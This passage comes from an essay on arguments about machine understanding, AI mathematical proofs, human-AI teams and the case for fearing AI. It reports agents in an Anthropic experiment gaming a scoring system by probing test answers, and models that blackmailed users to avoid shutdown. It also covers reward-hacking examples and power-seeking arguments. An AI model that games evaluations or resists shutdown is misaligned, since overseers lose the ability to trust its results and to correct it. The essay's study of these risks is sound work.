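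But Bishop's version of panpsychism is much stranger than the usual one. An ordinary panpsychist might credit a cup of tea with some dim experience suited to the sort of thing it is. In Bishop's version, the same seven seconds of tea contain the experience of watching a basketball game under one list of labels and the pain of a broken leg under another. If every object has every experience, calling a computer conscious gives us no information about it, and the difference between a person who is awake and one under anaesthetic must come from something other than the program. In his *Review of: "Artificial Consciousness"* (2023), Bishop still held that any computational account of consciousness leads to what he rightly called "a vacuous form of panpsychism". A panpsychist can avoid this result by limiting which labels count, but the same limit would let someone who thinks programs can be conscious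 escape the argument without accepting panpsychism.

Bishop's objection applies to programs, not to every artificial system. Anil Seth likewise doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, and in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* he links consciousness to being alive. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

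### Searle's Chinese room

Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He was responding to researchers who said their programs understood simple stories because the programs could answer questions about them. Bishop sets out a short version of the argument that Searle gave later.

1. Programs are formal, which means that they manipulate symbols without regard to what the symbols mean.
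2. Minds have content, because thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax, the manipulation of symbols, is not sufficient for semantics, their meaning.
4. So programs are not minds.

The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise, because the man in it has all the syntax a computer could have but does not know what his answers mean. Searle accepted that a machine could think, and he considered the brain to be such a machine.

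Researchers who train neural networks have often assumed that the Chinese room argument applies only to older AI, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand. Bishop disagrees, because the rule book could also contain the instructions for training a network. His 2015 chapter gives the example of a Google system that learned in 2012 to recognise cats from 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. The man in the room could do all of that network's arithmetic without learning that it had anything to do with cats.

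The best-known answer is the systems reply. It says that the whole system of man, rule book and paper might understand even if the man alone does not, much as a person understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word.

That answer works only if a man understands everything that goes on inside him, and he may not. One computer can imitate another so completely that the imitated machine opens files the host's own programs cannot read. Similarly, if somebody could run a Chinese speaker's whole program in his head, he might have two minds, and asking the English-speaking one what the other knows would not settle whether the other understands Chinese.

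Searle thought the systems reply absurd. It is strange, but so is the idea of a man running such a program by hand. A language model with a trillion parameters, if it uses them all, performs about two trillion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, the man would need about 63,000 years per word. Searle could fairly answer that speed should not affect whether symbols mean anything. But the third premise depends on how obvious the story feels, and it feels obvious because people picture a man with a book. Still, the systems reply shows only that the man's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence that the system doesn't understand it.

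According to the robot reply, the room lacks any connection to the world. If the computer were put in a robot with cameras and arms and could handle the things its symbols stand for, the symbols would come to mean something. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has already given up the claim that a program alone is enough. He then imagined the man inside the robot's head. The camera's signals reach him as more symbols, his replies move the robot's arms without his knowing it, and he understands no more than before.

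This counts against the idea that adding a camera gives the symbols meaning. It is less convincing if understanding a word partly consists of being connected in the right way to the thing it refers to, because those connections run through the whole robot and the man sees only what reaches his desk. Searle's answer might also imply that brains don't understand anything, since a brain receives only electrical pulses from the eyes and no neuron understands what they are about. Searle held that the biology of the brain has causal powers that produce understanding, but he never identified those powers or explained how to tell whether another kind of machine has them.

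Bishop also draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely acting in accordance with it. Kepler's laws describe the movements of the planets, but the planets do not follow them as a speaker follows the rules of a language. Similarly, a program's Chinese might fit the rules of the language without the program following them. The comparison is useful but limited, because a planet never departs from its law and then corrects itself, whereas speakers often correct their grammar and AI systems now often correct their own mistakes.

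He also cites an experiment in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues made an image classifier mislabel pictures by changing them too slightly for anyone to see. The same changes could fool a second network trained on different pictures. Those networks evidently did not recognise things as people do. But optical illusions fool people too, and the same illusions usually work on everybody, yet nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing they see.

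### Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem. It applies to any set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, has proofs a machine could check, and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. No such system can prove every true statement about whole numbers.

Gödel found a way to code proofs as numbers, so a statement about numbers can also be a statement about what F can prove. He then constructed a statement G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. Suppose F did contain a proof of G. Since a machine can check proofs, F could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false. A consistent system cannot prove both G and its opposite, so if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true.

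The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose made the argument famous in *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989. A computer that prints only what it can prove corresponds to some formal system F, so it can never print F's Gödel sentence, G. A human mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas and Penrose concluded that the mathematician is not that computer, or any other that somebody proposes.

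Paul Benacerraf found the weak point in this argument in 1967. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To go further than the machine, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. People may know this about simple systems, but a system that captured everything a mathematician could ever prove would be enormous, and nobody has seen it written down. Benacerraf thought a person could be a computer without being able to find out which one.

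People cannot safely assume that their own reasoning is consistent either. Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, built arithmetic on axioms he took to be laws of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction.

Penrose later offered a subtler version of the argument. Suppose that I am the formal system F. I know that my mathematical reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F must be sound, and so must F together with the assumption that I am F. This enlarged system has a Gödel statement, which I can now see is true. But the system cannot prove that statement, even though it was supposed to contain everything I could conclude on the assumption that I am F. Penrose concluded that I am not F. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from the claim to *know* that one's own reasoning is sound. That claim leads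 to a contradiction almost by itself, for any reasoner, computer or not. Since every mathematician has made mistakes, it is much easier to give up that claim than the idea that brains compute.

People have the same kind of blind spot. C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas in 1962 with a sentence along these lines: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Other people can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. That is a poor reason to think other people have a faculty that Lucas lacks.

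Today's AI systems also do not fit the description of F. A language model's output includes guesses, errors and contradictions, so a theorem about consistent systems does not limit what it can produce. Turing said in 1947 that a machine could not be both infallible and intelligent. The theorem does apply to the proof-checking programs that now test AI's mathematics, because each follows fixed rules. But such rules are enough to prove almost everything that mathematicians prove in ordinary work, so even a successful Gödel argument would concern only a small and unusual part of mathematics.

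### The proofs of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis might belong to that unusual part. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers lie on a single line. If this is true, the primes stay as close as possible to their expected frequency. Logicians have shown that the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that a certain mechanical check succeeds for every whole number. Gödel's G has the same form, so the hypothesis could be true but unprovable from the usual axioms.

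On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program, the kernel, checks every step against basic axioms, and that several kernels written in different programming languages guard against bugs in any one of them. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that all 175,187 files compile, that the theorem is the one Riemann proposed, and that the proof introduces no unproven assumptions.

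Alpöge's account, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of who thought of what. Mathematicians could already prove a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, Stepanov's, relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at the same point, which is found by differentiating. Whole numbers cannot be differentiated, so nobody knew how to transfer the method. Alpöge led the work to a setting where a substitute might exist, a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which would imitate some multiplicity. Claude then proposed how long the chain should be, in one line that Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". For a weighted count of the primes up to X, the proposed length was √X, so a count up to a million needs a thousand lifts.

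People had less to do with the autumn's other major result, a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October. Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991 that waves can focus very sharply only for a very short time. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved this in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension, and two other central conjectures follow from it, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a space can hold a needle pointing in every direction. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), the key was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The model produced the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean was ready a day later.

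These results refute the claim that machines cannot match what mathematicians produce. A person who proved local smoothing in every dimension would be among the leading analysts in the world. Bishop accepted in 2015 that computers would keep getting better at particular tasks, such as chess, driving and weather forecasting. Proving deep theorems was supposed to be different, because Penrose had argued that computation could not supply mathematical insight. Either these theorems did not need insight, or machines can supply whatever was needed.

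### Patience, knowledge or insight

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had given a reason to think that solving the Riemann hypothesis would take insight. He told an interviewer in March that mathematicians prize such problems because a solution would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

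An OpenAI model had earlier found such a connection when it disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a simple grid was close to the best arrangement. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, and says it neither trained it specifically for mathematics nor aimed it at this problem. The new arrangement gains roughly one per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, where Erdős had expected virtually no gain.

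The model used algebraic number theory, which few people would have tried on a problem about dots on paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports two mathematicians' explanations of why people had missed this approach. Thomas Bloom thought that a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, assume Erdős was wrong, want to extend the grid to other number systems, and know a specialised theory well. In Bloom's view, the AI met all four conditions through "superhuman levels of patience" and a very wide knowledge of techniques. Will Sawin explained that the obvious generalisation, taking ever larger pieces of one number system, only gives Erdős's bound again. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step. Sawin wrote that it was not obvious to any human why this should work.

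Bloom's explanation suggests that patience and knowledge can achieve much of what people had attributed to insight. An OpenAI model's proof in October of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis, also supports this. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that this proof combines many things people had already toyed with, though he thought at first glance that the full Riemann proof was completely different. But patience and knowledge do not obviously explain Sawin's switch or Claude's √X, each of which was a choice of one idea among a vast number of useless ones. Mathematicians mostly mean the ability to make such choices when they praise a colleague's insight, and if that is what insight is, machines have it.

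The way AI writes up its proofs is evidence against AI having mathematical insight. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes an AI paper on a problem in quantum computing that goes through routine preliminaries at length, then introduces the crucial idea deep in the text as if it were obvious. A mathematician who knew which step mattered would normally say so. The model may have been unable to tell the important step from the routine ones, or it may only have lacked training in writing for readers. Some great mathematicians have also been terrible at explaining their work.

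Yuen also wrote that the paper's Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". Many mathematicians said much the same about the Riemann proof. Tao said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", and compared the work to strip-mining, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the question in mathematics is why something is true and that "this doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists certainty and understanding among the things proofs provide, and the Riemann proof has so far provided only certainty.

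These complaints concern what people have gained, and are little evidence of what Claude itself understands. A proof that nobody can follow might come from a process with no grasp of the subject or from one with a better grasp than its readers. People have been in this position before without AI. The four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map, has had a computer proof since 1976, but Tao points out that it still has no conceptually clear one. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises the interviews in which he said this, which were recorded before Alpöge's announcement. In the same interviews, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished proofs that are hard to understand because their authors explained them badly from proofs too complicated to read in a lifetime. Nobody yet knows which kind the Riemann proof is. Alpöge expects others to simplify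 it massively, and he does not yet understand every argument in it himself.

On Bishop's view, Claude understands nothing. No person yet understands the whole proof either, so the most famous theorem in mathematics currently has a correct proof that nobody and nothing understands. This is odd but possible. Given enough millions of years, Searle's man could have carried out every step of Claude's computation and produced the 17 million lines of Lean without learning what a prime number is. Readers who found the Chinese room convincing before November have no reason to change their minds, since the thought experiment already assumed that the man's answers were perfect.

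Better evidence about insight would come from asking a model to shorten the Riemann proof, pick out the few files that contain its main ideas, and predict which other problems the method will solve. A system that had found the proof by luck would probably fail. If it succeeded, the only kinds of insight it could still lack would be the felt experience of seeing why something is true, or a grasp of meaning that makes no difference to what it can do. The Gödel argument doesn't address either of these, which are the subjects of Dancing with Pixies and the Chinese room. Bishop's claim about mathematical insight is therefore either false or adds nothing to his claims about consciousness and understanding.

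## Whether a person with an AI always beats the AI alone

Bishop's case against an explosion depends on the claim that a person working with an AI is always more powerful than that AI alone. Bishop reports no experiment on this claim, although it is the easiest step in the argument to test by experiment. Bishop told The Independent that it holds for "any given AI machine", so one clear exception would refute it.

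### Two readings of the claim

On a weak reading, a person with an AI can do at least as well as the AI alone, because the person can always accept its answer. This is almost a logical truth, since an extra option never hurts someone who knows when to use it. But a person who accepts every answer satisfies the weak reading while contributing nothing, and that would not hold back an intelligence explosion. Bishop's claim that the pair will be *more* powerful requires a strong reading, on which the person adds something the AI would not have supplied.

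People do not always know when to defer to the AI, so even the weak reading can fail in practice. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. A person checks every answer, corrects 60% of the AI's mistakes, and wrongly overrules 10% of its correct answers. The person fixes 30 mistakes but spoils 95 correct answers, so the team gets only 885 right. The table shows what happens when the same person checks better and worse AIs.

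| AI alone | Mistakes fixed per 1,000 | Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 | Person and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 80 | 84.0% |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 87.0% |
| 95% | 30 | 95 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 6 | 99 | 89.7% |

This person helps only if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, correct answers are 19 times as common as mistakes, so the person has to be 19 times as likely to overrule a mistake as a correct answer to break even. At 99%, the person has to be 99 times as likely. Someone who learned to overrule a better AI less often would do less harm, but a better AI's remaining mistakes are probably also harder to spot.

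### Team chess

Chess players have tried human-machine teams for longer than almost anyone. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a 1998 match in León, Spain, in which Kasparov and Veselin Topalov each played with a computer's help. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers caught both players' tactical mistakes, which cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

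A 2005 online tournament tested Bishop's claim more directly, because anyone could enter with any mix of people and computers. Teams of people and computers beat even the strongest machines, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs running three computers, and Kasparov credits their skill at making the machines examine the right positions deeply. So the strong reading held in 2005, at least for good teams. But the winners contributed more skill in managing chess programs than understanding of chess, and a program can also run several engines and compare their answers.

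The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of these "freestyle" events from 2005 to 2008, according to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. Engines kept improving, and Friedel (2026) puts their Elo rating at about 3600 in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. He also relays one expert's estimate that the world champion, even with unlimited time, could hope for one draw in ten games against one.

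Human-computer teams still compete in correspondence chess, where players may use computers freely and think about a move for days or weeks, as The Spectator Australia notes. Edwards (2023), a player in the World Final, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that powerful new engines have changed everything. In the world championship final that began in 2022, the first 126 games to finish were all draws, so evidently no finalist was adding enough to beat another finalist's engine. But the draws are weaker evidence against the value of human input than they seem. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a player could improve on the engine's moves and still only draw.

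Some correspondence players insist that they add something to the engine's play. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which recommends a database of such games, says that people and engines research openings together. A contributor to *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* describes looking for mistakes in published opening books, steering opponents into them, and comparing several engines whose weaknesses are known. These methods may well help one person with an engine beat another, but they don't show that the person would beat an engine working alone with the same days or weeks to think.

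In *Deep Thinking*, which Collins quotes in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov calls the period when people and machines were close rivals "a tiny dot on the historical timeline". The period when teams of people and machines clearly beat machines alone seems to have lasted somewhat longer. The teams' advantage in chess then became too small to detect, so chess does not support Bishop's claim that such teams "always" beat the machine.

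### Experiments on human-AI teams

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that each measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone. But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

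Across the experiments, teams tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 69%. This is likely because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Teams did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions. Creative work is closer to research, but few of the experiments covered it.

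Most of those AIs were far weaker than today's, but newer studies have used language models. *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (Ethan Goh and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 92 doctors were given written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only their usual resources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. The trial therefore supports the weak reading but gives no evidence for the strong one.

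Members of the public did much worse. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. Language models that received the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who talked to the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them, partly because they left out details when they described the problem. A real patient could not leave the AI to work alone, because someone has to tell it about the symptoms. The AI's score alone therefore comes from conditions that rarely occur outside a test, though a system that asked better questions could narrow the gap.

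Many studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, rather than with the AI alone. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast the answers to six questions. Access to an advanced model made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than access to a weaker one, even when the researchers had set up the advanced model to be overconfident. This shows that the advanced model helped people, but not whether their forecasts were better than the model's own.

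A 2025 programming trial from METR and its follow-up have the same limitation, because neither tested whether the AI would have done better without the developers. In the first trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up. In the follow-up, published in February 2026, returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR had trouble running the comparison because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which suggests that the tools had become very useful to them.

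### Nine agents and two researchers

An Anthropic experiment comes closer to the work that would drive an intelligence explosion. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to teach it. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The experiment scores each method by the share of a performance gap it closes. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it learned from correct answers. A training method that gets the strong model to 64.6% closes 23% of the gap, and one that gets it to 79.4% closes 97%. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat responses and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% in five days,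 at a cost of about $18,000.

The contest was uneven, since the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would work 112. The agents also started with the researchers' code and could submit as many attempts to the scoring system as they liked. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), their best method carried over to new material, closing 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method made coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

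The agents also had help from people, who picked the problem, partly because it has a single objective score. People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from, such as reweighting the training data. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and closed almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had, or somewhat under 69%. That is good evidence for the strong reading, because a few vague hints from people made a large difference. An AI might be able to write such hints as well. Wen and colleagues had Claude prepare a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse, but this doesn't show that Claude would be bad at writing vague directions.

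The researchers helped by pointing the agents in different directions. But the agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps, from proposing ideas to planning to writing code, than when left to organise the work themselves. Left alone, the agents ran small tests of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

The researchers' most important contribution may have been catching the agents cheating. On mathematics problems, one agent ignored the weak teacher because it had noticed the most common answer was usually right. Others worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the system. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Without someone to do that, a higher score would not reliably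 have meant a better method.

### Who had the idea

In the agents experiment, people supplied the directions and machines did the work. These roles were reversed in a November computer science paper, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026). A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining a group of towns. The paper gives a method that finds it in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network, without random choices.

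Researchers had wanted such a method for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent roughly two years on the problem. The practical gain is small, because the best earlier method without random choices was slower only by a factor of less than five for any network anyone could build, and a method with random choices had already reached the target.

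The three authors write that the AI model 6.2 Astra "entirely generated" the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their own part as carefully verifying the work, then simplifying and clarifying it. They added little if success means solving the problem, but a lot if it means producing a result that other people can trust and use.

The second standard matters because many AI proofs are very hard to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, apparently almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. Moshkovitz needed AI's help to read the paper on the problem she had worked on for years. She could imagine a happy future for mathematicians with creative ideas, with AI helping to check those ideas and carry them out. But in the spanning tree paper, seven weeks later, people checked ideas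 that came from AI.

Machines can also do much of the checking. On the day that paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI proofs of another old conjecture, that VP and VNP are different, which concerns how hard certain formulas are to compute. Both proofs came with versions in Lean, which Aaronson considers a higher standard of checking than journals normally demand. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they care about, but that is far less work than checking the proof.

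The Riemann proof is better evidence for Bishop's view. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for six weeks, according to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*. Alpöge says he led the work to the setting in which Claude proposed a crucial step. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". It is quite plausible that Claude would have failed without him. But we can't infer from one success by a team what Claude would have done alone, with or without six more weeks.

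### Whether what people add is enough

In these results, some teams do worse than their AI alone, so Bishop is wrong to say "always". People still add something in many kinds of work, but Bishop's conclusion follows only if an intelligence explosion would need what they add.

People still choose what is worth doing. Shivam reports Anthropic's view that models still have large gaps in their judgement when choosing goals. In an interview excerpted by Friedel, Kasparov says the machine amplifies both good and bad, and that the danger comes from the people who use it. But setting an important goal can take little work. A person could choose "Build a better AI researcher" once, and that goal would serve for every round of an intelligence explosion without the person's further involvement.

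A person can also take responsibility for a decision, which an AI cannot do. A doctor who approves a treatment answers for it to the patient and perhaps to a court. Society might reasonably insist on a doctor even if the AI were slightly more accurate alone. This is a reason to keep people in charge, but it does not make the pair more powerful, and a company that cared only about speed would have no technical need for the person.

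Human judgement is the most likely reason for Bishop to be right. If only people can tell real progress from a gamed score, every generation of AI has to wait for people to assess it. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, is already moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Anthropic says that alignment problems are often much "fuzzier" than the problems of making AI more capable. If that is right, the need for human judgement would slow safety work more than it slowed the intelligence explosion.

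## The case for fear

The best-known argument for fearing AI concerns machines that are very good at achieving their goals but have the wrong goals. The argument has four premises.

1. People may build machines far more capable than themselves.
2. Such a machine need not have good aims, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
3. Most final goals would give it a reason to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it.
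4. People may fail to give it the goals they intend.
5. So people may lose control of it and never get that control back.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the second and third premises their usual form. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon.

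It is hard to reach 90% with this argument. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up with 41%. To reach 90%, the four have to average more than 97%. But 41% would still be an appalling risk, and the same outcome may come about in other ways.

The first premise does not require an intelligence explosion, since a machine that took decades to surpass people could be just as hard to control once it had. Good's condition that the machine be docile amounts to assuming that the fourth premise is false.

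### Intelligence and good aims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be brilliant in that sense and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and goals vary independently, like the axes of a graph.

Bostrom gives several reasons why a sufficiently intelligent machine might not discover what is right and then do it. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, so knowing what is right might not be enough. Even if Hume was wrong, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might be extremely powerful without ever grasping moral truths.

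Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with a story that they continue in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book. In it, birdlike aliens have evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones, such as thirteen but not nine. One of them explains that a creature from elsewhere with different goals isn't disagreeing with them about whether thirteen is correct. A human could learn to identify correct nests perfectly and still have no wish to build one. Similarly, a machine could know what people call good and have no drive to pursue it.

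The orthogonality thesis is narrower than people often suppose. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that both paperclip-making AIs and nice ones are possible designs, and that the thesis does not predict which of them anybody will build. Bostrom also made a bolder claim, that an AI with a simple goal like calculating pi would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. Later developments have counted against this claim. Companies now train models on vast amounts of human writing, and the models discuss human values fluently, while nobody has a reliable way to give a language model exactly one goal of any kind. This makes a pure paperclip maximizer less likely, but it supports the fourth premise, because engineers who cannot give a model exactly the simple goal they intend are unlikely to succeed with a complicated one.

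Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise, that a machine could escape human control, requires general intelligence. Even a strong chess program considers only the board, but a machine that escaped control would have to consider much more, including the people who might switch it off. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes a goal as given. A machine with general intelligence could also question whether paperclips are worth making. If the two premises use the word differently, they cannot be combined, and the argument is invalid.

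The reply is that a machine can ask that question and still keep its goal. Bostrom argues that an agent judges any change of goal by its current goal, so a machine that wants to make paperclips has reason to reject a new goal that would lead it to make fewer. Müller and Cannon would need to show that reflection leads every kind of mind towards aims that people can live with. It has not done so even among humans, who have been reflecting on their goals for thousands of years. I. J. Good and John von Neumann, for example, were both highly reflective but did not converge on one set of values.

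Reflection sometimes changes final goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. A reflective machine might likewise drop a bad goal or a good one, which makes it harder to predict and not clearly safer.

### Survival and resources as means to an end

Bostrom lists five things that help with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, having better technology, and having more resources. An agent can pursue them without any instinct to do so. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns, which people fill in without having a drive to.

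Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources a machine uses. Suppose its goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to recheck the count. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the machine has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence would want to stop people from building a rival. It would not control when people might build one, so even a young AI might be under pressure to act early.

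A machine's motive to keep the same goal could also slow an intelligence explosion. The machine would have reason not to build a more intelligent successor until it could be sure that the successor shared its goal, which is the same problem people face with the machine itself. If this problem is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a machine may have good reason to refuse to design a better one, as one did in a story that Good dismissed.

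In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough to show that machines would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Defenders of the argument mostly show that power would help with a wide range of goals, which is a much weaker claim than the one they need.

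The most rigorous attempt to close this gap is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. They showed, roughly, that for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, keeping options open is at least as good as closing them off. For example, an agent that cares only about the state it ends up in might choose between shutting down, which leaves it in one state forever, and entering a room with three states, any of which it can stay in. If the four states are assigned different values at random, shutdown is the best in one case out of four, so three-quarters of such agents will avoid it.

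Thorstad answers by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states, then by the same counting, 97% of agents would go there. Either people can make machines safe this easily, or an intelligent machine would see the sheep-counting states as much alike, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict what it would do.

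Thorstad is right about the theorem. Real machines do not get their goals at random, so what matters is which goals training produces. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall their experiments of the year before, in which models from across the industry would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. The researchers had built those scenarios to elicit such behavior, and blackmailing one user is far less serious than seizing power over humanity. But the results do mean that trained models sometimes resist being stopped, which the theorem could not establish.

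### Getting the goals wrong

Developers do not write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, as saying that they are instead "sort of growing it". Training can go wrong when the reward measures the wrong thing. One program, rewarded for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Training can also produce a goal that works during training but fails elsewhere. A program that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when it was put in places with plenty of keys. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials.

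Thorstad, who collects these examples, thinks we can't learn much from them because they come from systems that are too simple. He presented Russell's case to GPT-4o, an older language model, and asked whether it would consider infecting everybody. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

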